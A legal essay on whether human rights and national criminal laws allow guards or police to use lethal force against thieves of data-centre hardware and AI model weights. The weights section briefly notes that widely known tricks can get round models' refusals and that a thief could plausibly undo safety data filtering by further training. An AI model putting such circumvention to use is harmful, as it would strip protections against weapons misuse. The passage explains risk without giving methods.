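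By 2016 the Strasbourg Court's case law was confused. Collins and Ashworth point out that the Court had repeated the words "for good reason" in several judgments, but in two of them seemed to ask only whether the belief was honest. They argue that English law complies with Article 2 only on the second approach, and that the High Court had ignored this inconsistency. The Grand Chamber's ruling in *Armani Da Silva*, two and a half months after the High Court's, largely settled the matter in favour of honest belief.

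Wang (2018), in *The Police Are Innocent as Long as They Honestly Believe*, thinks the Grand Chamber should instead have required the United Kingdom to change its law. She describes a police officer who killed a man in 1999 after mistaking a table leg in a plastic bag for a sawn-off shotgun, and who escaped conviction. She also notes that English law is much stricter about duress, the defence for people who commit a crime because of a threat. Their fear must be reasonable, and even then duress is no defence to murder. The law oddly demands more of someone threatened by a gangster than of an armed policeman who makes a mistake.

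Under current case law, English law probably complies with Article 2. It need not use the phrase "absolutely necessary", since *McCann* allowed national law to use different words. Still, when someone kills because of an honest but unreasonable mistake, a manslaughter conviction would be better than a full acquittal, especially for a guard, since a company can train its guards to tell a torch from a pistol, or at least to wait until they can see which it is.

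### A guard at a business site

The householder defence does not cover a guard at an ordinary business site. The building must be a home or armed forces accommodation, and a data centre is neither. The Act treats a workplace as part of the home if it connects internally with the living quarters of someone who works there, so a shopkeeper who lives above his shop may qualify, but a guard who only sleeps in a chair on the night shift would not.

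Even at home, the extra latitude applies only when the householder is defending himself or another person, not when he is only protecting his goods. If a burglar is already climbing out of the window with a laptop, the ordinary rules apply to the householder, although politicians presented the amendment as help for people facing burglars.

Those ordinary rules let a guard use force to protect property. He can also rely on the crime-prevention defence in section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967. BSDGB's *Law Relating to Self Defence* describes defendants whose defence failed because there was no crime to prevent. One was an anti-war protester who had damaged military bases to stop a crime of aggression, which English law did not recognise as a crime. Theft is a crime, so a guard who catches a thief will not fail for that reason, but if he has killed an unarmed man to save a server, a jury will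 almost certainly find the force unreasonable.

Courts may also expect more of a hired guard than of a householder. In *Webster*, a man died after one of two bouncers held him in a headlock for eight minutes while they waited for the police. Prosecutors decided not to charge the bouncers, but a court ordered them to reconsider because they had paid too little attention to a police sergeant's evidence that headlocks are "inherently very dangerous". They reconsidered and again brought no charges. In *Collins*, the High Court of Justice said that because a bouncer's job is to restrain people, what is reasonable for him may differ from what is reasonable for a householder without that experience.

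The European Court of Human Rights has also treated restraint as a danger to life. In *Saoud v. France* (2007), police held a man face down on a balcony for more than half an hour and he died, and the Court found a breach of Article 2. Guards without guns can therefore still kill a thief, so a company that forbids its guards to carry them should also teach the guards to turn a restrained thief on his side and check that he can breathe.

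### The jeweller in Nice

On 11 September 2013, two robbers attacked Stephan Turk, a 67-year-old jeweller in Nice. According to the International Business Times UK, they kicked and punched him and forced him at gunpoint to open his safe. They then left on a scooter with the gems. Turk ran after them and fired three shots, one of which hit Anthony Asli, aged 18, in the back and killed him.

Investigators charged Turk with voluntary (intentional) homicide and placed him under house arrest. In The Local's *'I'm the real victim' says vigilante Riviera jeweller* (2013), he blames the robber's family for the death. In 2018 an assize court, where jurors sit with professional judges, convicted him over the killing and gave him a five-year suspended sentence.

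Article 122-5 of the French penal code has separate rules for defending people and defending property. Its first paragraph lets someone defend himself or another person against an unjustified attack, if he acts during the attack and his response is not disproportionate. Its second paragraph covers acts that interrupt a serious offence against property. These must be strictly necessary and proportionate to the offence, and they may not include intentional killing, whatever the property is worth.

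Turk could have relied on the first paragraph if he had shot a robber who was pointing a gun at him in the shop. Once the two men were riding away on their scooter, the attack on him was over. The robbery of his goods was arguably still going on, but the second paragraph could not excuse him if he meant to kill. Article 122-6 creates a presumption in favour of people who defend themselves against violent thieves, but prosecutors can rebut it, and the fact that Turk shot one of the men in the back as they left is good evidence against it.

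French law comes close to Article 2 here, except that its exclusion covers only intentional killing. If a guard shoots at the tyre of a van full of stolen servers and accidentally kills the driver, the exclusion does not apply, and a court has to decide whether the shot was strictly necessary and proportionate to the theft. When police use force, Article 2 covers unintended deaths as well as intended ones. A French judge can reach much the same result for the guard by holding that no theft justifies a serious risk of killing someone.

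Turk's sentence was light for a killing. In *Nikolova and Velichkova v. Bulgaria* (2007), the Court objected to suspended sentences for two police officers who had fatally beaten a man, partly because of the message this sent to other officers. The Court would probably leave a national court more freedom in sentencing an elderly shopkeeper whom robbers had just beaten. Turk's conviction still made clear that killing a man who was leaving was a crime.

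### Germany: defending goods without weighing them

German law lets owners use more force. Section 32 of the criminal code justifies any defence that is necessary against a present and unlawful attack, including an attack on property. The law does not normally weigh the thing defended against the harm to the attacker, as Hefendehl explains in *Die Notwehr (Teil 1)*, lecture notes for law students in Freiburg. Even killing the attacker can be lawful. The usual justification is that the defender protects the legal order as well as his own property, and that right need not give way to wrong.

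The defender must still choose the mildest means that will reliably work. If he has time, he should normally threaten to shoot before firing, and fire at less vulnerable parts of the body before risking a fatal shot. But if only a dangerous shot will stop the thief, the defence can be necessary even though the thief threatens nobody.

*Grenzüberschreitende Rachegelüste* (Penkuhn 2016) works through an example written for law students. A man breaks into a neighbour's luxury car and starts the engine. A passer-by with a pistol fires into the air. When the man drives off anyway, the passer-by shoots at the car, knowing he might kill the driver, but misses. Under section 32, the attack on the owner's property is still going on because the thief is taking the car away, and by then only a shot can stop him. The same shot by a police officer would be hard to justify under *Toubache*.

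German courts and scholars recognise some exceptions. In *Die Notwehr (Teil 2)*, Hefendehl gives the example of a paralysed garden owner who shoots with an air rifle at a boy eating cherries in her tree. The harm is so far out of proportion to the loss that she cannot rely on section 32. But he warns that lawyers must apply this exception very narrowly, and suggests that section 32 may still protect a defender who seriously injures someone over goods worth about €50. A rack of AI servers would be worth far more than any such limit.

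A ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice shows that fleeing thieves have some protection. According to a teaching case from the legal publisher Verlag Österreich, robbers were running away from a man's house when he fired several shots, and one hit a robber in the back near the terrace door and killed him. The man felt his life was in danger, partly because of a report the day before about another robbery whose victim had died. But he knew the robbers were moving away and were not aiming a weapon at him, and he thought they had taken nothing. He fired to stop them coming back.

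The court held that the killing was neither justified nor excused, as the title of the BGH's *Keine Rechtfertigung oder Entschuldigung bei Tötung eines flüchtenden Räubers* (2015) indicates. Its summary stresses that the shooter fired at chest height without warning and believed the robber had no loot. Because of that belief, the ruling is a limited guide to cases where a thief is carrying off a bag of hard drives. In a well-known case from 1920, Germany's highest criminal court accepted that an owner could shoot at thieves who were running off with his fruit. A German court today would probably be much less tolerant of shooting over fruit, but the 2015 ruling does not settle how it would treat shooting to protect expensive goods.

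### Does Article 2 limit section 32?

Most German scholars think that Article 2 leaves section 32 untouched. They argue that the Convention binds states, not private persons, and that the reference to death sentences in Article 2(1) shows that its drafters had state power in mind. They also think the member states wanted to give individuals more protection, not to take away their existing rights of self-defence. The teaching outline *Übersicht Notwehr* describes this as the view of the overwhelming majority in Germany and cites the commentary by Perron and Eisele for the opposing view.

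The minority argues that a private person should not have more power to kill than the police. The usual reply is that the law may restrict the state more tightly than individuals. That is generally true, but it does not explain why a thief's life should be worth less when a guard shoots him than when an officer does. An owner alone with a thief may also lack the back-up and training that police have. This is a reason for excusing the owner's mistakes, but not for letting him kill deliberately over goods.

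A third group, following the criminal law scholar Claus Roxin, relies on the word "intentionally" in Article 2(1). On this view, the Convention forbids an owner from killing a thief on purpose, but not from firing a shot that he accepts may kill. Penkuhn rejects this, partly because it relies on a narrow German meaning that the word need not have in the official English and French texts. The Strasbourg court has also applied Article 2 to unintended deaths since *Stewart*. Nearly everyone who shoots at a thief wants mainly to stop him, so this reading would protect hardly any thieves.

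Penkuhn accepts that the Convention has some effect between private persons, but his view is close to the majority's. He argues that a strict ban would leave a thief better off than an owner who can save his goods only by deadly force, and concludes that such a killing breaches the Convention only if other means were available. This confuses two conditions, because even a last-resort killing needs a permitted purpose. The driver in his example could have lost his life over a car for which the owner might get compensation.

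The majority is right that a German guard cannot himself violate Article 2, but that leaves open whether Germany would violate it by having a law that acquits him. The High Court observed in 2016 that the Strasbourg court had not yet had to specify what Article 2(1) requires of the content of a state's criminal law. If such a case arises, Germany can argue that its courts limit how section 32 applies, much as the United Kingdom argued about Gibraltar's constitution. That argument would be weak if a German court had just acquitted someone who deliberately killed an unarmed thief.

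Swiss law limits self-defence even though, as Bommer (2023) explains in *Das deutsche Notwehrrecht*, Swiss lawyers also see it as protecting the legal order. The Swiss code requires the defence to be appropriate to the circumstances, and Swiss courts do not allow anyone to kill or gravely injure a thief to save property. In a 1981 case, a thief had snatched a briefcase holding two years' earnings, which the owner could not insure. The owner, a very good shot, brought him down with a bullet that grazed his lower leg. Switzerland's highest court accepted this as only just lawful.

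A police officer who fired that shot would have difficulty justifying it in Strasbourg, because the Swiss rule depends mainly on the injury caused, while Article 2 also covers the harm that could easily have resulted. The briefcase case offers no reassurance to a guard with poor aim.

German law also addresses whether a guard who steps in front of a van may then shoot the driver in self-defence, which Strasbourg has not settled. According to Hefendehl, most German lawyers deny self-defence to anyone who deliberately provokes an attack so that he can injure the attacker. But a person who behaves lawfully and in a socially acceptable way keeps the full right, even if he knows he may provoke somebody. A guard who blocks the exit to stop a theft would probably keep his right to defend himself, but he would lose it if he did so to get an excuse to shoot.

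### Arrest by a private guard

Many European countries, including England, France and Germany, let private persons arrest criminals they catch in the act, though the conditions differ. Article 2(2)(b) refers to "a lawful arrest" without specifying who makes it, so its words could cover an arrest by a guard if national law permits it.

This would help a private guard very little, because *Nachova* rules out lethal force in most arrests of thieves, and a guard can hardly claim a wider power than the police officer to whom he is supposed to hand the suspect. He can also let the suspect go more easily than an officer can, since nobody expects him to pursue anyone beyond the gate.

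National law also limits the force a private person may use to make an arrest. In England, section 3 allows only reasonable force, and the householder amendment does not extend to arrests. German courts have held that the private power of arrest does not justify shooting at someone who runs away, so a German owner who shoots a thief relies on section 32 instead. A guard may therefore block a door, hold a thief's arm or sit him down until the police come, but the power of arrest will not justify shooting him if he breaks free and runs.

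### When a guard's act is the state's

A guard's shot can count as the state's own act when he uses powers or a status the state has given him. The Strasbourg Court will then apply the whole of Article 2(2) to it, as it did with the major in *Lesura*. In *Avşar v. Turkey* (2001), the Court held Turkey responsible for a killing that involved village guards, civilians the state paid and armed to help fight Kurdish militants.

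Police officers with second jobs raise the same problem. The Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA reports in *The ECHR found Ukraine responsible for the beating of a man* that a state is responsible for the actions of an off-duty officer if he uses his official status or powers. The state could therefore be responsible for what an officer does after he shows a thief his police badge while working weekends as a guard. If he never mentions that he is a police officer and uses the company's equipment, the state has a better argument that he acted privately.

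The state may also be responsible if its officials are behind a private person's violence. In *Angelova and Iliev*, the Court put killings by private persons with the "collusion" of state agents in the same category as killings by the agents themselves. If a police commander tells a company's guards to fire at a van, Article 2 still applies even though the guards do the shooting. The case of the two guards in Bucharest was closer to this situation than most.

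A government cannot escape its duties by hiring a company to perform them, as the Court held in *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment in a private school. A state that pays contractors to guard prisoners remains responsible for how the guards treat them. Guarding a private company's servers is different, because the company is protecting its own property. Contractors guarding a government data centre fall somewhere in between, but a state that armed them and wrote their orders would find it hard to argue that it was not responsible when they fired.

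In most thefts from a private site, then, the guard's act will be his own rather than the state's. People can still complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but the complaint has to concern what the state did or failed to do, for example in its investigation. Two people who said that guards from a private company had beaten them at a café in Ukraine in 2015, with a truncheon, an electroshock device and tear gas, complained to the Court under Article 3, among other articles.

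### Guards and police at the same scene

Confusion is likely when guards and police work side by side. In 2010, protesters in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv tried to stop workers felling trees in a park and clashed with guards while police were present. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of its judgment in *Chernega and Others v. Ukraine* (2019), Ukraine had no clear rules dividing responsibility between the police and the private guards. The Court found that this breached the state's duty to keep the protests peaceful. It also found a breach because the Ukrainian courts had convicted protesters of disobeying the police without considering how much the guards' involvement had confused matters.

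The Ukrainian Helsinki Human Rights Union's *ECHR confirmed that activities of so-called thugs against peaceful gatherings in Ukraine* lists further failings by the authorities. They had not dealt properly with the guards' use of force, made sure that people who might use force could be identified, or explained why the police did so little to intervene.

*Chernega* concerned the right to peaceful assembly under Article 11, which does not cover thieves in someone else's server hall. But the failings in that case would be at least as serious where the guards have guns. A thief who sees an unmarked guard running at him in the dark may take the guard for a rival criminal and fight back, much as Sorin Pârvu apparently took the plainclothes police for a gang. If nobody knows whether the guards or the police are in charge, each may assume that the other has checked whether the thief is armed.

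Police who share a site with guards therefore need to agree beforehand who gives orders, who may approach a suspect and when the guards must withdraw. The guards should wear something that identifies them and their employer. If a guard uses serious force, the police have to investigate it as they would any other violence, even if they had been working with him.

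## Iceland, 2017–2018: the theft of computers from data centres

In the winter of 2017–2018, a gang broke into four data centres in Iceland, which is bound by the Convention, and stole several hundred computers. The computers mined bitcoin, earning new units of the digital currency by doing the calculations behind it. Someone stealing AI servers would also have to get past the same kinds of fences, alarms and guards. The police caught the gang, apparently without anyone firing a shot, but never recovered the computers.

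### The burglaries

The crimes took place between 5 December 2017 and 16 January 2018, according to the charge sheet quoted in Modern Consensus' *New documents shine a light on Iceland’s ‘Bit Bitcoin Heist’*. The gang took 100 machines in the first burglary. On 15 December they entered a building in Borgarnes, apparently through a window where a ventilation fan was broken, and disconnected 28 running machines in about five minutes. They also tried twice to break into a data centre at Ásbrú. Alarms foiled both attempts, the first according to Crowdfund Insider's *Six Alleged Bitcoin Mining Equipment Thieves Convicted in Iceland* and the second, at Christmas, according to Modern Consensus.

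The largest theft took place between three and five in the morning on 16 January. The charges described five men dressed as security guards (Crowdfund Insider's *Charges Laid in Notorious Iceland Bitcoin-Mine Robbery Cases*). Their uniforms were a type the security firm had stopped using in 2014, but the alarm code from that year still worked. They took 225 machines. The court papers name Advania, a data centre company, as the victim, though Crowdfund Insider names another firm. The guard on duty that night denied taking part, but the court convicted him and sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

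Early news reports put the total higher. Bjarnason (2018) reported in *Bitcoin heist* that thieves had taken about 600 computers worth almost $2 million. The counts reported after the verdict add up to 353, and CryptoGlobe (2019) values the computers and parts at nearly $1 million. Security Affairs reproduced a list of stolen parts that included 600 graphics cards, which may be where the figure of 600 came from.

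The court convicted seven men and sentenced their leader, Sindri Þór Stefánsson, to four and a half years in prison. According to Crowdfund Insider, the others received between six months and two and a half years, but Modern Consensus gives longer terms for some of them. They also had to pay Advania 33 million krónur, about $274,000.

The police traced the gang through ordinary detective work. Stefánsson had hired vans in his own name, and roadside cameras had recorded them. When the police searched his mother-in-law's house, they found a van hire agreement and a hand-drawn plan of Advania's server room in a pair of his jeans. They also monitored electricity use across the country for signs of the stolen machines, but this did not work.

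A lawyer would therefore struggle to argue that Article 2 allowed anyone to shoot at this gang. Shooting at the van might have saved the computers, but Article 2 does not permit lethal force for that purpose. Making an arrest is a permitted purpose, but the police arrested the thieves without shooting. They had already arrested Stefánsson once, in December, and he was free again in time for the January burglary, but the only crimes that shooting him in December might have prevented were more thefts.

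Stefánsson escaped from a low-security prison and flew to Sweden. Police later arrested him in Amsterdam. He said he had thought he was free to leave because the order detaining him had expired. If it had expired, Article 2 would not have allowed lethal force to stop him leaving, because it allows such force to prevent an escape only if the person is "lawfully detained". Even if his detention was lawful, *Guerdner* would have ruled out shooting an unarmed prisoner who posed no danger.

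### Recent thefts of AI hardware

Thieves now steal data-centre equipment on a much larger scale, often while it is being moved. NBC News found that they took more than $100 million worth in the United States between June and late October 2026, according to WinFuture's *Immer raffinierter* (2026).

*Nvidia-Hardware im Wert von 11,4 Millionen US-Dollar gestohlen* (Schräer, 2026) describes one such theft. On 29 August, a lorry with a food haulier's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland, California, at the scheduled time. The load, worth an estimated $11.4 million, never reached Texas, and nobody noticed until early September. Armed guards in Oakland would probably not have stopped the theft, because the collection would have looked normal to them.

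Thieves stole a trailer of server equipment from an industrial estate near the Harz mountains in Germany, as Tageblatt's *Sattelauflieger mit Servertechnik gestohlen* (2026) reported in September. The loss was in the millions, though the load may not have included AI chips.

Some thieves use violence. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* reports that gangs have rammed escort vehicles from behind and used a manoeuvre to make them spin. If a gang did this to a police escort in Europe, the officers could rely on the defence-of-persons ground, but only while the ramming put them in danger.

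### The same night with an armed guard

If the guard on duty on 16 January had been honest and carried a pistol, what he could lawfully do would have depended partly on whether he was a police officer, whose shots must satisfy Article 2(2), or a private guard, who relies on national law.

If a police officer on guard first sees the thieves cutting through the fence, he may switch on the lights, shout, call for help and arrest them. He may not shoot, because under *Kakoulli*, guards have no extra power over people who cross a boundary. A private guard may not shoot either. Even German law, which sometimes allows killing to protect property, requires the mildest means that will reliably work, and at Ásbrú an alarm was enough.

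The thieves get inside, and the officer finds five men in guards' uniforms in the server room. Being outnumbered is not in itself an attack, however frightening it is. If one of the men reaches into his jacket and the officer shoots, a court must ask under *Armani Da Silva* whether the officer honestly believed that the man was drawing a weapon. A court would find that hard to accept if the officer had no other sign of danger and the man could have been a colleague reaching for his pass. English law also judges a private guard by his honest belief. After *Dumitru*, police commanders should have told the officer in advance when to wait for help rather than confront a group alone, and a security company would be wise to tell its guards the same.

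The men then carry the machines to a van. They are unarmed and ignore the officer. *Nachova* prohibits him from using potentially lethal force, but he can still grab one of them, lock the gate or park a car across the exit. The real thieves had up to two hours, which might have been long enough for other officers to arrive.

Whether a private guard would have a defence for deliberately killing one of the men at this stage depends most on the country. He would almost certainly have none in England or France, but a German court might acquit him if only a dangerous shot could stop the theft. He would probably lose the German defence if police beside him could arrest the thieves, because shooting would no longer be the mildest effective means.

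If one of the thieves held a knife to a colleague's throat, the police officer and the private guard would each be allowed to shoot if that were the only way to save the colleague. *Chebab* supports this for the police officer, and the law on defending other people protects the private guard in England, France and Germany.

What he may do is less clear if the thief promises to release the colleague in exchange for the code to the gate. If the guard could be sure that the thief would keep his word, shooting would not be absolutely necessary, because giving up the computers would save everyone. But he can rarely be sure, and a man holding a knife to someone's throat may use it anyway. The Court does not seem to have decided whether a guard must give in to such a demand. He should at least not refuse just to save the computers, because that would risk both his colleague's life and the thief's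 for the sake of property.

Finally, the thieves release the colleague and drive off. Under *Toubache*, the officer may not shoot at the van merely to stop it escaping. Even if the man with the knife is driving, the officer would need evidence that he was about to hurt someone else. A private guard in England or France would be very unlikely to justify a fatal shot at this point. A guard in Germany could again argue that the theft was still going on.

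Arming the guards in Iceland would also have been risky, because the guard on duty on 16 January was later convicted with the thieves. *Sašo Gorgiev* requires states to choose carefully whom they arm. Companies have a practical reason to take the same care, since thieves who recruit an armed guard also gain access to his gun.

### Does the value of the hardware matter?

The Icelandic machines cost about $2,000 each. The hardware stolen in Oakland was worth about $1.9 million a pallet, so one pallet was worth about twice as much as everything the Icelandic gang took. At that price, a $300 million cluster of AI servers would fill nearly 160 pallets.

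The rule under Article 2 is the same for the theft of a rack or a cluster, because protecting property is not an aim for which the article permits lethal force, and the property's price is not a factor in the *Stewart* test. A higher value might make an arrest more important, but under *Nachova* the use of lethal force to make that arrest depends on whether the suspect is violent or dangerous.

The owner of the cluster could object that money also saves lives. Governments accept this when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth its cost, and $300 million would pay for many junctions. But the same argument would let police shoot an accountant fleeing after a $300 million tax fraud, which hardly anyone thinks would be justified, even though the fraud would take money directly from public services.

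Prices also change quickly. By the time Modern Consensus reported on the Icelandic court papers, one model of mining machine was selling on eBay for $179. If price mattered, a guard could have used more force against the same thief in December 2017 than after the market collapsed. Location affects the price too, and it would be strange if a thief's right to life depended on where he planned to sell stolen chips. Schräer quotes Olaf Groth, of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that some Nvidia chips can sell for about twice as much outside the United States.

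A very large theft may also be easier to stop without shooting. Thieves would need several lorries and probably a forklift to remove 160 pallets, which would give the guards time to close the gate and call the police. A small bag of expensive chips is easier to carry away, but its value does not make the thief more dangerous.

The value of the goods can still matter indirectly. A gang that wants an $11 million load may be more likely to bring weapons. That is a good reason for the police to send more officers and give them protective equipment, but not for an officer to shoot sooner. An expensive load is also an obvious target, so the state will find it harder to excuse poor planning if police are guarding it. In national law, the value of the goods may affect how much non-lethal force is reasonable.

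### Equipment that keeps people alive

The case for an exception is strongest for equipment that people's lives depend on. Suppose thieves are about to unplug servers that control the machines in a hospital's intensive-care ward. An officer who shot them would be protecting the patients, and the price of the servers would be irrelevant.

The shot would still have to fall under one of Article 2's grounds. The defence-of-persons ground requires "unlawful violence". A court would surely find violence if someone knowingly cut a climber's rope, even without touching the climber. It is less clear that a thief is violent if he unplugs servers without knowing that they keep patients alive. The arrest ground may fit better, because the rule in *Nachova* protects only people who pose no threat to life or limb, and this thief poses one even if he doesn't know it. The Court does not seem to have decided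 such a case.

The state would probably have to show all of the following:

1. Patients were likely to die or suffer serious injury soon if these particular servers stopped.
2. No spare server, battery or member of staff could have kept them safe.
3. The shot could prevent the harm.
4. The officer had no gentler way to stop the thief, such as telling him what the servers did.
5. The officer knew these facts when he fired, or honestly believed them for good reasons.

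The second condition will usually be the hardest to meet, because servers also fail for reasons other than theft and a well-run hospital prepares for such failures. If the hospital had no backup, the authorities might have to explain why they had let patients depend on a single rack.

Timing also makes the third condition difficult to meet. The gang in Borgarnes disconnected 28 machines in about five minutes. Once a thief has unplugged a hospital's server and is carrying it away, shooting him will not restart it, and the patients need a doctor or a backup system immediately. The officer would have to stop the thief before he unplugged it, when he might be close enough to grab.

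Most AI clusters would not meet even the first condition. If thieves interrupt a model's training, the company loses time and money, but normally nobody's life is in immediate danger. A cluster that runs a model for hospitals is more likely to meet it, though the company could often move the work to another data centre. A guard who does not know what the servers are doing cannot assume that lives depend on them.

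## Stolen model weights: can later danger to life justify lethal force?

Copying model weights onto a drive puts nobody in immediate danger, because the model keeps running, whereas unplugging a hospital's servers may endanger patients within minutes. But someone may later use the stolen copy to help kill people, and a guard who shot the thief could argue that he was defending those people, not the company's property.

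This is probably the best argument the owner of an AI model has under Article 2, because it does not depend on what the model is worth. It would still fail in nearly every realistic case, mainly because the danger is too uncertain and too far in the future.

### The case for shooting

AI companies usually keep the weights of their most capable models to themselves. Customers send questions and receive answers, so the company can watch for misuse. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers, and block information needed to build a chemical or biological weapon.

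According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two products have identical weights. Fable is available to anyone and has extra safeguards on top, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Someone who stole the weights could run them without those safeguards.

Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and that training does remain in the weights. But Anthropic acknowledged that many widely known tricks can get round refusals in most of today's models. It had also removed some material from its training data to make the model less dangerous, but thought a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo the effect by training the model further.

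Some people do seek this kind of help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could cut those users off because they were using its computers, but it could not cut off someone running a stolen copy.

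Suppose a police officer guarding a data centre sees a thief leaving with a drive of weights. If the thief escapes, he can make any number of copies, and nobody will be able to retrieve them all. The officer's lawyer would argue that shooting the thief was the last chance to protect the people a later user of the model might kill. The lawyer could cite *Kelly*, which allowed soldiers to consider a suspect's possible future crimes when they shot at him, and *McCann*, which excuses an officer who honestly misjudges a danger.

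### How much a stolen model would help a killer

Anthropic sorts its models by how much they could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, puts the model at CB-1 rather than CB-2 because several weaknesses limit its ability to replace those experts.

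The danger is real enough for Anthropic to take seriously, but it is hard to measure. In one trial it reported, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, without safeguards scored 63%. Every participant still made critical errors.

Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This shows that a high score on a written test may not turn into laboratory skill, but it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model stolen today, because models have improved a lot since mid-2025.

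A stolen model adds to the danger only if it is better than what a killer could get without stealing anything. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best of them on 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score first reached 93 days earlier by a model sold by a company. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

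Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models that Anthropic places at CB-1, was the first to reach Kimi's score. The score measures general ability, not knowledge of weapons, so Kimi may be less useful to a poisoner than Fable without its safeguards. Even so, someone who stole Fable 5.1 in December would get a model that scored no higher than a free one.

The argument for shooting is stronger if the thief takes a model that the company has not released. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between an unreleased model and the best free one could be much longer than three months. An unreleased model may also have abilities that no published test has measured. But a guard will rarely know whether the drive holds an unreleased model.

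### Whose violence the shot would prevent

The defence-of-persons ground can cover shooting someone who would not commit the violence himself. For example, a man might be running to hand a detonator to a bomber in a crowd. If shooting him were the only way to prevent the explosion, a court would surely accept that an officer who shot him was defending the crowd.

The guard's lawyer can therefore say that the thief is like the runner. But the runner is bringing the last missing part to a particular person who is about to kill. Most people who steal weights probably want to sell them, save the cost of training a model, or learn how a rival built it, and a buyer may want the same things. Before anyone dies, the weights have to reach someone who wants to kill, and that person, not the thief, has to decide to do it and succeed.

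In *Toubache*, the Court refused to treat a burglary suspect in the back of a car as dangerous on the basis of what the driver had just done. The thief with the drive has a stronger claim to be judged separately from the person who misuses the model, since the two may never meet. If the thief knows that his buyer is planning a massacre, he is much closer to the man with the detonator and may well be guilty of helping to murder, but the guard would need some evidence that he knows.

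*Kelly* gives less support here than it seems to. The trial judge, Carswell, weighed both the suspects' own future crimes and the risk that letting them go would encourage others to continue the armed insurrection, a phrase he took from an earlier case. The European Commission of Human Rights repeated his comparison of the harms but mentioned only the suspected terrorists' own freedom to go on killing. Its decision therefore concerned people who, as the soldiers saw it, would very probably kill again themselves, which is very different from a thief who may sell a file to a stranger.

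The same problem arises if the officer relies on the arrest ground. *Nachova* protects thieves whom the officer knows to be harmless, though the officer's lawyer would argue that nobody carrying such a model is harmless. But a killer could use the stolen model only after a lot of further work, and it also has harmless uses, such as accounting. If carrying something that others might one day misuse made a person a threat to life, the rule would not protect someone who had stolen a chemistry textbook.

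### Months away, or the last chance?

The test in *Toubache* helps the guard because it covers danger that would arise if the suspect escaped, but that danger must be "very clear and imminent".

Anthropic expected that making a biological weapon would take months, and thought that people without expertise would probably need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or longer. It was not certain, since someone might get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. Even then, deaths would not follow within minutes or hours of the theft, as they might if an armed man drove off towards a crowd.

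The guard's best reply is that "imminent" should refer to the last chance to act. Once the thief has copied the file, it is too late to stop the file spreading, even if nobody dies for a year. If captors plan to kill a hostage on Friday but the door is unlocked only on Tuesday, he may fight his way out on Tuesday. A version of this idea appears in *Kelly*, where Carswell thought the checkpoint was the only place where anyone was likely to be able to stop the car.

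This is a good objection to a rule that considers only how soon the death would happen. But the hostage knows who will kill him and when. Without that kind of certainty, a last-chance rule has hardly any limit, because there is a last chance to stop nearly everything that might contribute to a death. The police may have only one chance to stop a man who is buying a kitchen knife and may be planning a murder, but they cannot shoot him for that reason. The Court's test requires the danger to be clear as well as imminent, so even under a generous reading of "imminent", the danger would still have to be clear.

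Computer attacks could follow a theft much faster than biological ones. A model that is good at hacking can be used as soon as someone installs it on suitable hardware, perhaps the same day. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as stronger at cybersecurity tasks than any model it had released before, and gave attacks on critical public infrastructure as an example of the misuse its safeguards are meant to prevent. The shorter delay does not resolve the other problems with justifying lethal force. Most computer crime is about money or secrets and kills nobody, and the guard would still have no reason to think that this thief was about to shut down ventilators in a hospital ward.

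The 2017 French law on police firearms lets officers shoot someone who has just killed or tried to kill, to prevent them from doing so again. As quoted by the European Court of Human Rights, it requires "real and objective" reasons to think a repeat is probable. The rule was written for a gunman moving from one café to the next. A thief carrying model weights clearly does not meet it, because he has not tried to kill anyone.

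### A sum that favours shooting

Someone might answer that even a small chance of a huge disaster matters more than the life of one thief. In an invented example, one thief in 1,000 passes the weights to somebody planning a mass killing, one such planner in 100 succeeds only because of the model, and each successful attack kills a million people. Each theft then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an attack, which is an expected loss of ten lives. If shooting always kills the thief and always stops the theft, each shooting takes one life and saves ten on average.

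Compare a robber who is pointing a pistol at a guard's colleague and has an even chance of firing and killing him.

| | Chance of an attack | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | May an officer shoot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber with a pistol | 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes, if nothing less will stop him |
| Thief with weights | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | No |

The thief is twenty times as dangerous as the robber in terms of expected deaths, yet only the robber may be shot. This is because the legal test is whether the person in front of the officer poses a clear danger, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack is not a clear danger, however many people might die. If officers shot 100,000 such thieves, they would on average prevent one attack and kill 99,999 people whose thefts would not have led to one.

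Still, on these numbers the shootings would save 900,000 lives overall, so a defender of the legal rule has to explain why that is not decisive. One reason is that nobody knows the true numbers. If one planner in 10,000 succeeded because of the model, instead of one in 100, the expected loss would fall from ten lives to a tenth of a life, and the shootings would kill ten times as many people as they saved. A guard cannot tell from the evidence from Anthropic and Hong's laboratory which figure is closer to the truth.

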